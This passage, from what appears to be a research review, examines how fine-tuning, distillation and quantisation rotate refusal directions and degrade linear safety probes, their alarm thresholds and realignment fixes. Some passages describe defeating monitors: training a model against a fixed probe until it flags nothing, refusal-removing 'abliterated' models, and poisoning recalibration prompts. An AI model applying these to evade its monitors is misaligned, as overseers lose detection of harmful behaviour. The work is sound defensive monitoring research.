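| Distillation | 46.7% | 0.976 | 2.92 | 32% |
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 1.000 | 2.77 | 69% |
| No replay | 38.3% | 0.891 | 2.43 | 65% |
| Supervised replay | 1.2% | 0.827 | 2.51 | 6% |
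| Distillation | 4.9% | 0.995 | 2.79 | 71% |

In Mistral, the refusal direction rotated by about 43 degrees after training without replay and 44 degrees after training with supervised replay. Yet the model trained without replay answered 70 per cent of harmful requests, while the one trained with replay answered 1 per cent. The angle therefore doesn't show whether a model became more or less likely to refuse. The direction's length fell in both cases, so it doesn't separate them well either.

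Distillation left the direction almost unchanged and preserved most of the original Mistral's tendency to answer harmful requests. Supervised replay made the model refuse far more, including 66 per cent of benign requests that looked unsafe, up from 13 per cent. Combining the two methods kept the cosine at 0.96 and reduced harmful answers to 7 per cent, so refusal can change greatly without a large rotation.

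In the two Llama models trained with the stored examples, suppressing the direction removed 71 per cent of refusals after distillation but only 6 per cent after supervised replay. Before suppression, the supervised model refused every harmful request in this test. Its refusals no longer depended mainly on the direction that the usual method finds.

These tests use one fixed layer and token position per model, and only 60 requests for each suppression test. The −29 per cent for Mistral means refusals increased, but the model had initially refused only about nine of the 60 requests, so the increase is two or three responses.

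### Public fine-tunes with almost any cosine

Controlled runs cover only a few kinds of data. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, measured fine-tuned models published by others. For eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the cosine similarity between each model's refusal direction and the original ranged from 0.18 to 1.00. The researchers also scored each model on safety, cyber misuse, refusal of benign requests and general ability. The losses below are in points out of 100, and a negative loss is an improvement.

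| Checkpoint | Cosine | Safety loss | Average loss on four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | 0.18 | 14.2 | 14.3 |
| Pretrained base | 0.40 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| code-instruct | 0.41 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| CyberXP Agent | 0.86 | 2.0 | −3.7 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | 0.88 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| APIGen-FC | 0.98 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | 0.98 | −6.2 | −3.0 |
| Abliterated | 1.00 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The rank correlation between the cosine and the average loss was only −0.45 for these eight models. It was −0.23 after adding four fine-tunes of Qwen3-1.7B, and no stronger than −0.3 across 20 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Han and Takahashi conclude that the direction's geometry cannot replace behavioural tests for deciding whether to deploy a model.

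The average includes general ability and over-refusal, which don't necessarily change with the refusal direction. With the safety loss alone, the rank correlation for the eight Llama models is about −0.8, even without the pretrained base. The link with safety in this family is therefore stronger than the weak overall figure suggests.

The four Qwen models show the opposite pattern. The model tuned to use software tools had the lowest cosine, 0.71, and its safety score rose by 18.5 points. A coding model had a cosine of 0.97 and lost 13.5 points. Four models are too few to establish a reliable trend, but these two are enough to rule out a fixed cosine threshold for safety. Even within the Llama family, two models with cosines of 0.40 and 0.41 lost 17.5 and 3.1 points, respectively.

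The correlation may be weak partly because the measurements are noisy. Choosing another layer or averaging over more tokens changed the cosine by about 0.5 for several models, with no change in their behaviour. The safety scores are also noisy, since the three AI judges in the wider study all agreed on only 22 per cent of the responses. Even if the real correlation is stronger, anyone using the cosine as a warning would face the same noise.

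The model called Abliterated, whose publisher had tried to remove refusal, lost only 1.9 points on safety, so the removal had little effect in these tests. Its cosine of 1.00 is therefore not a strong counterexample. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model tuned to comply with harmful requests also had a cosine of 1.00, but its tuning changed only layers after the one where the researchers measured the refusal direction, so the measurement couldn't have detected any change.

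### How refusal and its direction come apart

The estimated direction is a difference between two averages, so a shift that harmful and harmless requests share doesn't change its angle or length. The shift can still change what the model refuses, as in the earlier example of two classes moving together past a fixed threshold. Lowering both groups along the refusal axis can leave harmful requests too low to trigger a refusal in later layers, and raising both can make the model refuse harmless requests as well. An upward shift would fit the over-refusal after supervised replay, though the study doesn't report one.

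Refusal can also weaken because harmful requests activate the direction less strongly. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a medical fine-tune of Llama-2-7B-chat. At layer 13, the contribution of harmful requests along the original refusal direction had fallen by about a quarter. Changes in that layer's own weights caused almost none of the fall, so the signal from earlier layers must have been weaker.

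The original direction still worked in the medical model. Strengthening it at that layer reduced the success rate of an automated attack from 31 to 4 per cent, while strengthening the medical model's own direction reduced it only to 25 per cent. Chhabra and colleagues attribute the difference to the original direction's selectivity, because it responded much more to harmful requests than to harmless ones at the last token of the request. The medical model refused all the plain harmful requests both before and after this repair, so the weaker signal was apparently enough for those requests but left less margin against an attack.

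A model can keep refusing after its refusal direction rotates substantially if later layers change along with the direction, or if the model has more than one way to trigger a refusal. For example, if harmful requests score high on both axis A and axis B, and a high score on either is enough to trigger a refusal, then suppressing A alone won't stop the model from refusing. Something similar may have happened in the Llama model after supervised replay, although its refusal could also depend on a direction at a different layer.

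The original direction can still work when the cosine is low. Han and Takahashi strengthened the original model's refusal directions in each fine-tune. This raised the average of the four scores by 6.5 points in Aegis-SFT-DPO, whose cosine was 0.18, but lowered it by 1.8 points in Vikhr-Instruct, whose cosine was 0.98. Fine-tuning may also have left the original direction largely intact in the weights. In the small models, the weight changes aligned with it about as much as they would with a random direction.

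## Probes trained before an update and used after it

A probe can monitor a deployed model by scoring the activations for each request and flagging the request if the score passes a threshold. This takes far less compute than running a second model as a guard. Training a probe requires labelled examples, so its owner would like to keep using it after the developer updates the model. But if the update has rotated the relevant direction by 30 or 40 degrees, the old probe may no longer measure what it was trained to detect.

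Two studies from 2026 tested whether probes trained before an update still work after it, and their results seem to disagree. Both score a probe by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

### A benchmark in which many probes fail

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on the instruct versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, personal information and high-stakes situations, and to distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound unsafe (the "refusal-compliance" probe). Duan then updated the models in up to twelve ways and ran the unchanged probes on the new activations. The updates included quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, and LoRA fine-tunes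 on general instructions, safety data or privacy data. QLoRA is LoRA training on top of a quantised model.

With six layers and five copies of each probe, this gave 2,520 cases.

| Update | Cases | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
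| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The 2,520 cases provide much less evidence than 2,520 independent cases would. Merging a LoRA update into the weights gives almost the same model, and almost the same cases fail. The five copies of each probe share most of their training data. The fine-tuning results in the table come from only eight training runs, four per model. The QLoRA runs used only safety data, while the LoRA figure averages over three kinds of data, so the table can't show that quantising first makes fine-tuning more damaging.

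The results varied even more between probes:

| Probe | Median AUC before | Median change | AUC fell by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% |

A third of the cases for each probe involve quantised models, where large drops are rare. Among fine-tuned models alone, the counts imply that large drops occur in between 82 and 86 per cent of cases for the privacy probe and between 8 and 12 per cent for the refusal-compliance probe.

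### Large rotations with little loss

In October 2026, Tsatsos reported nearly the opposite in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, then ran them on the developer's instruct version of each model and on a distilled version that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples from its R1 model, most of them reasoning traces.

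The prompts came from XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts with alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?") and 200 unsafe ones with similar wording. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt that were not in its training data. The table also shows how far each update rotated the safety direction, which Tsatsos computed the same way as the refusal direction, but from the XSTest prompts.

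| Base model | AUC on base | Distilled: change, angle | Instruct: change, angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003, 35° | −0.006, 34° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011, 35° | +0.017, 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003, 31° | +0.027, 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010, 31° | +0.006, 17° |

The 95 per cent intervals for the distilled models include losses of up to 0.045, and they are somewhat too narrow because the training sets overlap. On prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark that was not used to train the probes, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

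Sampling error explained little of the rotation, since correcting for it changed the cosines by at most 0.03. The rotation also had little to do with safety in particular. Tsatsos built 38 directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation rotated them by comparable amounts.

A preliminary run included models trained from the same base models by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base models' activations, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models, and the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. Because the activations had barely changed, Tsatsos rightly doesn't count these models as evidence that probes still work after reinforcement learning.

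### Why a turned direction can leave a probe working

Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow two bell curves with the same spread, and let $d'$ be the gap between their averages divided by that spread. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. If the two classes are also round clouds in activation space, a probe at an angle $\theta$ to the line between their centres sees the gap shortened by $\cos\theta$, while the spread stays the same. It therefore keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation.

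In the distilled Llama model, a newly trained probe has an AUC of 0.930, which corresponds to a $d'$ of 2.09. After a rotation of 35.1°, the old probe should keep 82 per cent of that $d'$, or 1.71, which gives an AUC of 0.886. Even if rotation reduces $d'$ as much as this simple model predicts, the AUC falls by only about 0.04.

The old probe's actual AUC on the distilled model was 0.897, which is 0.033 below the new probe's. It is only 0.011 below the old probe's score on the base model, because distillation made the prompts easier to separate. Comparing a probe only with its earlier score therefore understates how much rotation lowers its AUC.

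Across the four distilled models, $\cos\theta$ predicts that the old probe will keep between 0.82 and 0.86 of the separation, but it kept between 0.88 and 0.98. The angle is a poor predictor because the same angle can arise in different ways. In an invented example, the base model separates the classes by 2 units along axis A, the spread is 1, and the probe uses only A.

| Change | Gap along A, B | Angle | Old probe's AUC |
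|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2, 0 | 0° | 0.92 |
| The gap turns | 1.64, 1.15 | 35° | 0.88 |
| A gap appears along B as well | 2, 1.4 | 35° | 0.92 |

In the last row, the probe misses the change completely because it gives B no weight. This is likely to happen if the base model's activations barely varied along B across prompts. B would then need a large weight to affect the score, but probe training penalises large weights, so the weight stays near zero.

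This explains how AUC can stay high after the direction rotates, but it doesn't fully explain why the old probe keeps more than $\cos\theta$ of what a new probe achieves, since a new probe could also use the gap along B. If the spread along B is also 1, the new probe reaches a separation of 2.44 and the old probe's share is 0.82, which equals $\cos 35°$. If the spread along B has grown to 3, the gap there adds little, so the new probe reaches only 2.05 and the old probe's share is 0.97. A new probe trained on fewer than 450 prompts may also not use B well.

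The excess over $\cos\theta$ is uncertain. Its interval excludes zero only for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and among the instruct models the share was above the predicted $\cos\theta$ in two families and below it in the other two.

The $\cos\theta$ rule also fits the small losses under quantisation. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, simulated 4-bit quantisation of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and found a cosine of 0.965 between the old and new refusal directions. Estimates from separate halves of the data within the quantised model had a higher cosine, 0.980, so the direction had turned slightly. A turn of this size, about 15°, would lower an AUC of 0.946 to 0.939, a loss close to the medians in Duan's benchmark.

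### Which differences could explain the disagreement

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Duan | Tsatsos |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Instruct | Base |
| Training | LoRA and QLoRA | Distillation, or the developer's own post-training |
| Concepts | Harm, privacy, stakes, refusal-compliance | Unsafe against unsafe-sounding prompts |
| Input | Chat format | Raw text |
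| Tokens | Last one | Average of the last eight |
| Layers | Six fixed layers | Best layer on the training prompts |

The choice of concept accounts for much of the disagreement. Duan's refusal-compliance probe also uses XSTest, and its median loss was only 0.005, so the studies nearly agree where their prompts overlap. Most of the failures in the benchmark come from concepts that Tsatsos didn't test.

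Some of the difference between Duan's probes comes from the AUC scale, because a given loss of separation lowers AUC less when AUC is near 1. When the median AUCs are converted to $d'$, the privacy probe's separation falls by about 31 per cent and the refusal-compliance probe's by about 8 per cent. A 31 per cent loss would have lowered the refusal-compliance probe's AUC from 0.993 to 0.953, which is still less than the 0.05 drop that counts as a failure. This fixed cut-off therefore makes accurate probes look more robust than they are.

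XSTest probes sometimes perform worse after an update, however. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained probes on XSTest and then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and 7B on refusals. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, quote average AUC losses of 0.051 to 0.097 across layers for the ordinary probes after LoRA training on only 256 or 512 examples.

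Token position is another plausible cause. In chat format, the last token of the prompt is a marker just before the reply, where fine-tuning probably changes activations most. When Duan read activations from the response instead of the prompt in 12 cases, the loss rose from 0.030 to 0.082. Shire and Kim averaged over all prompt tokens in nine LoRA fine-tunes of Mistral-7B and found a median loss of about 0.009. For the SFT step of OLMo-2-7B, averaging over the user's tokens gave a slight gain in AUC, while reading the last token of the chat format gave a loss of 0.048. The last-token measurement also used a newly selected layer, so position may not be the only cause.

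Layer choice probably matters less. Tsatsos ran a simpler probe at every layer, and the largest average drop in AUC was 0.030. But averages can hide failures that Duan's method would count. At a fixed layer of the distilled Llama model, AUC fell by 0.019 on average, but by 0.125 on prompts about historical events and 0.062 on prompts about privacy. Each group had at most 75 prompts, so these figures are noisy.

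Distillation on 800,000 examples did less damage than small LoRA updates, so the amount of training can't explain the results. The content of the training may matter more. Safety training did the most damage to Duan's harmfulness probe, while privacy training lowered its score by only 0.017. But the privacy probe's score fell by 0.13 to 0.15 after each of three updates, so training on private data can't fully explain its weakness. Duan suggests that the privacy probe relies on fine details, such as whether an actual phone number is present, which may lie along low-variance directions that fine-tuning easily displaces.

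Neither study varies concept, token position and training one at a time. Running Duan's privacy probe on the distilled models at both token positions would help to separate their effects.

### Realigning the activations

A probe that has lost accuracy may have lost its information or only its bearings. To find out, Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a linear map $A$ from the new activations back to the old ones. With least squares, for example, the map is

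$$A = \arg\min_{A}\sum_i \lVert x_i^{\text{old}} - A\,x_i^{\text{new}}\rVert^2.$$

The old probe then reads $A\,x^{\text{new}}$. Nobody has to label any prompts, because each old activation serves as the target for its new counterpart.

Of 216 cases in this test, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them. The criterion was lenient because a case counted as repaired if it recovered half the lost AUC, but the typical result was much better. Privacy probes returned to an AUC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update, and harmfulness probes ended slightly above their original AUC. Pairing activations with the wrong prompts, or using a random rotation as the map, made the probes far worse.

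A linear map can rotate, stretch and mix the new activations, but it can't restore a distinction that fine-tuning has erased. Since realignment worked, the distinction must have survived in a form that a linear probe could use. Retraining the probes gives similar evidence, recovering a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUC in 42 cases. Realignment is the more specific test because a realigned probe keeps its old weights, while a retrained one might succeed by finding a different cue.

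A probe that still works after an update does not show that the model still acts on the information the probe detects. Duan's probes worked almost as well after quantisation, but Varshney cites a study by Kadadekar in which 4-bit quantisation lowered refusal rates by 12 to 68 percentage points.

Despite 111 successes out of 111, realignment is also not fully dependable. *Fighting the drift*, an anonymous October 2026 submission described by Shire and Kim, tested probes across SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning in OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the gap between old and retrained probes appeared after SFT, the stage at which Ravulapalli and Chadha also saw the largest change in OLMo-2-7B. Realignment closed much of the gap, but it sometimes fell short of a retrained probe's accuracy or did worse than leaving the old probe unchanged.

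Bakker and Louizos use a probe whose inputs are the angles between a prompt's activation and those of a few hundred fixed example prompts, called anchors. This avoids fitting a map. After an update, the owner runs the anchors through the new model as well. If fine-tuning has rotated all the activations together, the angles stay the same. On XSTest, probes using angles computed over all layers at once held up better than ordinary probes after LoRA and QLoRA training, but single-layer versions did less well.

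### Alarm thresholds that stop working

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not detect the failure described earlier, in which both classes shift together past a fixed threshold. If harmless scores follow a bell curve and 1 per cent of them trigger the alarm, raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations increases that share to 15 per cent. In a constructed example, Varshney shifted all the scores in this way, and accuracy at the old threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550.

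Tsatsos's probes show signs of the same problem. At their default threshold, they flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts in the base models and 38 to 68 per cent in the distilled ones.

Shire and Kim measured the effect across 16 public updates in November 2026. They set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, then replaced the model without changing the probe or threshold. On one dataset, replacing Mistral-7B v0.1 with its instruct version raised the false alarm rate from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent and the share of harmful prompts caught from 40 to 79 per cent, while AUC fell by only 0.006.

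A probe that starts missing harmful prompts is more dangerous than one that raises too many false alarms, because it doesn't prompt as many complaints. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the false alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of its former level, but the share of harmful prompts caught also halved, from 74 to 37 per cent. AUC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. The probe would have met Duan's criteria in both cases, and in every other main comparison in the study.

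The false alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons where the probe was trained on a base model and both models were given raw text. In the other nine comparisons, mostly updates to instruct models in chat format, it doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. For OLMo-2-7B, the rate rose almost sixfold at SFT and by only 5 or 6 per cent at each of DPO and RLVR. The SFT step also switched the input from raw text to chat format, which may account for part of the increase.

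A second anonymous submission, *The base case*, reports similar results. According to Shire and Kim, it tested probes on checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B and found that rankings stayed stable while thresholds shifted. Updating an already post-trained model moved the thresholds less than updating a base model did.

The total amount of drift is a poor guide to this failure. Between the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer tested, yet the false alarm rate tripled. What counts is the small part of the drift that lies along the probe's direction. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 100 steps on either general instructions or safety data, and measured how far the average harmless prompt moved:

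| Training data | Length of shift | Cosine with probe direction | Movement along the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 17.5 | −0.0014 | −0.02 |
| Safety data | 22.3 | 0.0352 | 0.78 |

Safety training and general training both shift representations nearly at right angles to the probe's direction, but the shift from safety training is large enough to change the probe's scores anyway. Averaged over layers, the false alarm rate was off by a factor of about 4.6 after safety training and 1.4 after general training. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful.

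A probe's failure after an update can be deliberate. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training a model against a fixed probe moved the model's harmful completions across the probe's boundary until the probe flagged none of them, though a new probe could still have distinguished them from benign ones.

A shift in the average is only part of the story, because the spread of the scores changes too. If harmless scores have an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and roughly follow a bell curve, the false alarm rate at threshold $T$ is

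$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{T-\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

Adjusting the old scores for the new average and spread reproduced the change in the false alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 comparisons. Adjusting for the average alone did so in 46. The owner can also use the formula to check for such changes with only stored harmless prompts. In the first group, this check detected 92 per cent of the layers where the rate had doubled or halved, while a check based on AUC detected 2 per cent.

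Realignment doesn't reliably fix the probe's threshold. It kept the AUC high in all of Shire and Kim's tests, but with a least-squares map the false alarm rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 updates. With a map restricted to rotation, it was off by that much in 13 of the 27.

Setting a new threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts works better. In the first group, this brought the false alarm rate back to within 2 per cent of its target, but the Mistral probe caught 35 per cent of harmful prompts, down from 40 per cent before the update. The stored prompts must resemble those that set the original threshold, and nobody else should be able to edit them. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 with harmful prompts chosen for their high scores, the new threshold rose so far that the probe caught less than 2 per cent of harmful requests.

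## Whether drift in alignment concepts tracks changes in behaviour

If a probe becomes inaccurate after a model is updated, that may not indicate anything about how the model now behaves. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, measured activations and behaviour in the same models to see whether they change together.

The University of Cambridge team started with four instruct models: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained copies of each on competition mathematics or programming problems, using either SFT or RLVR. They then tested 15 behaviours that have little to do with either subject, including refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy, stereotyping, instruction following and power-seeking.

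Averaged over the two subjects, this gives 60 scores for each training method. The mean absolute change in score was 4.96 percentage points under SFT and 1.53 under RLVR. The SFT changes ranged from −26 to +18 points, with about as many improvements as losses. Under RLVR, 47 of the 60 scores stayed within 5 points of the original by a statistical test, compared with 32 under SFT. Only three scores clearly changed under RLVR, all in Llama-3.1-8B, which resisted jailbreaks better and endorsed fewer stereotypes but hallucinated more.

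The gap between the methods partly reflects how much training each involved. On mathematics, SFT ran for 351 steps with a learning rate that peaked at $2\times10^{-5}$, and RLVR ran for 150 steps at $5\times10^{-6}$. Allowing for the decay in SFT's learning rate, AdamW could move a weight about five times as far under SFT as under RLVR on mathematics, and about twice as far on code. RLVR also included a small penalty for departing from the original model's outputs. Each combination of model, method and subject ran only once.

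### Seven correlations

For seven of the behaviours, Elcock and colleagues also built a concept direction from contrasting examples, such as power-seeking and neutral choices. They recorded activations at the last input token, at the layer where the two groups were easiest to separate. They then compared the distance between the group averages before and after training:

$$\frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{pos}} - \mu_{\text{neg}} \rVert_{\text{tuned}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{pos}} - \mu_{\text{neg}} \rVert_{\text{original}}}.$$

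A ratio below 1 means the averages have moved closer together. SFT lowered the ratio for several concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, while RLVR left most ratios near 1.

The ratio compares only lengths, so it does not detect rotation. Unlike the class separation $G$ defined earlier, it also does not account for the scatter within each group.

Across checkpoints, the change in this distance correlated with the change in behaviour for all seven concepts. The widths of the intervals that Elcock and colleagues report imply about 20 checkpoints. But the checkpoints came from only four models and two subjects, and those that share a model and a subject are not independent. The last column shows how wide the intervals would be with only eight independent points, one for each pairing of model and subject.

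| Concept | Correlation | Reported 95% interval | Interval with eight points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −0.95 | −0.98 to −0.88 | −0.99 to −0.74 |
| Refusal | 0.81 | 0.54 to 0.92 | 0.25 to 0.96 |
| Self-awareness | 0.81 | 0.60 to 0.93 | 0.25 to 0.96 |
| Sycophancy | −0.78 | −0.91 to −0.49 | −0.96 to −0.17 |
| Stereotyping | 0.69 | 0.38 to 0.88 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.65 | 0.29 to 0.85 | −0.10 to 0.93 |
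| Coordination | 0.57 | 0.19 to 0.82 | −0.23 to 0.91 |

On this stricter count, four of the correlations would still exclude zero, and power-seeking would remain strong.

A high correlation could still arise with no direct link between the two changes if more training, or harsher training, changed both. Suppose half the checkpoints come from RLVR and half from SFT, and the group averages are four within-group standard deviations apart on both measures. Even if the measures are unrelated within each group, the overall correlation is 0.8. Correlations within each method would be more convincing, but Elcock and colleagues report only the pooled ones.

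The negative correlations are also a problem. Elcock and colleagues suggest that a direction may represent the absence of a behaviour, or that some scores run the opposite way. The first explanation can't be right, because swapping the two groups leaves the distance between them unchanged. The second doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the tests for coordination and power-seeking both measure how often a model prefers the undesirable option, yet one correlation is positive and the other strongly negative.

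A different mechanism could produce both signs. Five of the seven behaviours, including these two, are measured with questions that have answers A and B. If training made a model worse at telling the two kinds of answer apart, its choices would move towards an even split. A trait it had shown 20 per cent of the time would become more common, and one it had shown 80 per cent of the time would become rarer. This is only a conjecture, but if it is right, a behavioural test is needed to tell whether a trait is growing or fading when the distance shrinks.

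### Sycophancy recovers while the distance grows

In some SFT runs, sycophancy worsened early and later moved partway back to its original level. The activations moved further from those of the original model at every checkpoint, even while behaviour was recovering. Elcock and colleagues suggest that early updates interfere with many features at once, while later ones become more specific to the task. Other behaviours never recovered. In Qwen2.5-3B trained on mathematics, for example, instruction following was down by 7.4 points at the first checkpoint and by 11.8 at the last.

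The distance rose steadily in both cases, so it could not have distinguished them on its own. In Jin and colleagues' card-game models, reinforcement learning similarly restored lost accuracy without returning the model to its earlier representation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning moved about a sixth as far as a fully fine-tuned one but ended up more capable.

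*RL's Razor* compares distance in activations with other predictors of forgetting. In its main test, a small image network learned to recognise digits and clothing, then trained further to tell even digits from odd ones. The researchers measured forgetting as the accuracy it lost on clothing. The size of the activation change explained 52 to 55 per cent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96 per cent for the KL divergence between the original and tuned models' outputs on the digit task. For a given amount of activation change, forgetting depended on whether the network had trained by SFT or reinforcement learning.

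Output divergence is less reliable in language models. It explained 71 per cent of the variation in *RL's Razor*, while *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, which corresponds to about 27 per cent. Still, output divergence takes little compute and needs no access to activations, so an internal measure ought to outperform it before anyone uses it instead.

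### Shifts along persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors* (July 2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues had argued more specifically that movement along the direction for a character trait goes with a change in that trait, and that researchers can estimate the change before training. They studied three traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate) in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The vector for each trait is a difference between average activations, like the vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues later followed through pretraining.

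To measure the shift caused by fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues ran the original and tuned models on the same prompts and averaged the activations at the last token before the reply. They projected the difference onto the trait's unit vector $\hat v$:

$$s = \hat v^\top(\bar h_{\text{tuned}} - \bar h_{\text{original}}).$$

Unlike the distance ratio, $s$ has a meaningful sign. A positive value means the model starts its replies from a position further towards the trait.

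The models were fine-tuned either on data that openly displayed one of the traits or on flawed answers in subjects such as medicine and mathematics, with mild and severe versions of each. The shift along a trait's vector correlated with how strongly each model later showed that trait, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97. When the researchers paired a trait with the vector for a different trait, the coefficients were still between 0.34 and 0.86. Much of the relationship may therefore come from bad training data having a general effect on several traits at once. The researchers also deliberately chose widely varied data, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain than among ordinary fine-tunes.

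These shifts are measurements on models that have already finished training. The screening method comes first in time. For each training prompt $x_i$, it compares the supplied response $y_i$ with the response $y_i'$ that the untrained model would give by itself:

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat v^\top\big[a(x_i,y_i) - a(x_i,y_i')\big],$$

where $a$ is the average activation over the response. If the supplied responses average 3 units along the sycophancy vector and the model's own average 1, then $\Delta P = 2$, and training will probably push the model towards sycophancy. If the model already flatters to the same degree, $\Delta P$ is zero, however sycophantic the data look. Chen and colleagues found that this difference predicted trait expression after training well. It can also rank individual examples, so a developer can remove the worst ones.

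This is a real forecast, but it doesn't use drift, because the researchers compute $\Delta P$ before the model changes. $\Delta P$ measures how far the data are from the model's current behaviour.

### What a forecast has to beat

Behaviour alone can also give good forecasts. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five instruct models to give unsafe or sycophantic advice on one subject and counted how often the fault appeared on others. The two rates $p$ followed roughly the same line in every model, once converted with the inverse of the normal distribution function $\Phi$:

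$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}).$$

If $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.6$, which are invented values, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 84 per cent of the time would give unsafe advice on the other subject 54 per cent of the time. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line on four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median share of variance explained was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice, though the fit was poor for some models. Elcock and colleagues' correlations have not been tested on models left out of the fit.

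Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, set a similar standard for predicting side effects. They raised one of 24 traits at a time and measured how the others changed. For SFT, the best predictor was the result of the same experiment on other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Instructing the model to display the target trait and measuring the others, without any training, gave 0.58. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 gave about 0.35. Hunter and colleagues also found that models changed in characteristic ways whichever trait was targeted, so a drift measure could appear predictive just by capturing this shared change.

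### Holding the outputs in place

If drift contributes to behavioural change, then limiting drift should limit the change. Elcock and colleagues tried this with KL-regularised SFT, which adds a penalty for departing from the original model's next-token probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

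Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original. The results cover 112 detailed scores from two of the models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

| Penalty β | Average change | Clearly changed | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary SFT) | 4.68 points | 32 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 |

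The activations moved back towards their original values too. In Qwen2.5-3B trained on mathematics, the distance ratio for refusal was 0.87 with the weakest penalty and 0.92 with stronger ones. The penalty also undid some improvements, because it pulls the model towards its original behaviour, whether good or bad.

The penalty doesn't guarantee this result, because it applies to the training problems and the behavioural tests use other prompts. But it constrains outputs directly, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect on outputs from its effect on activations. The activations may have stayed closer to the original only because the penalty limited changes to the outputs.

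### New facts that displace old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, come closer to identifying a mechanism. They fine-tuned each model on 8,000 facts it could already recall reliably and 8,000 it could not, then tested it on other reliably recalled facts held out of training. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on the held-out facts rose to 93 per cent while it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed high when the training data contained only facts the model could already recall.

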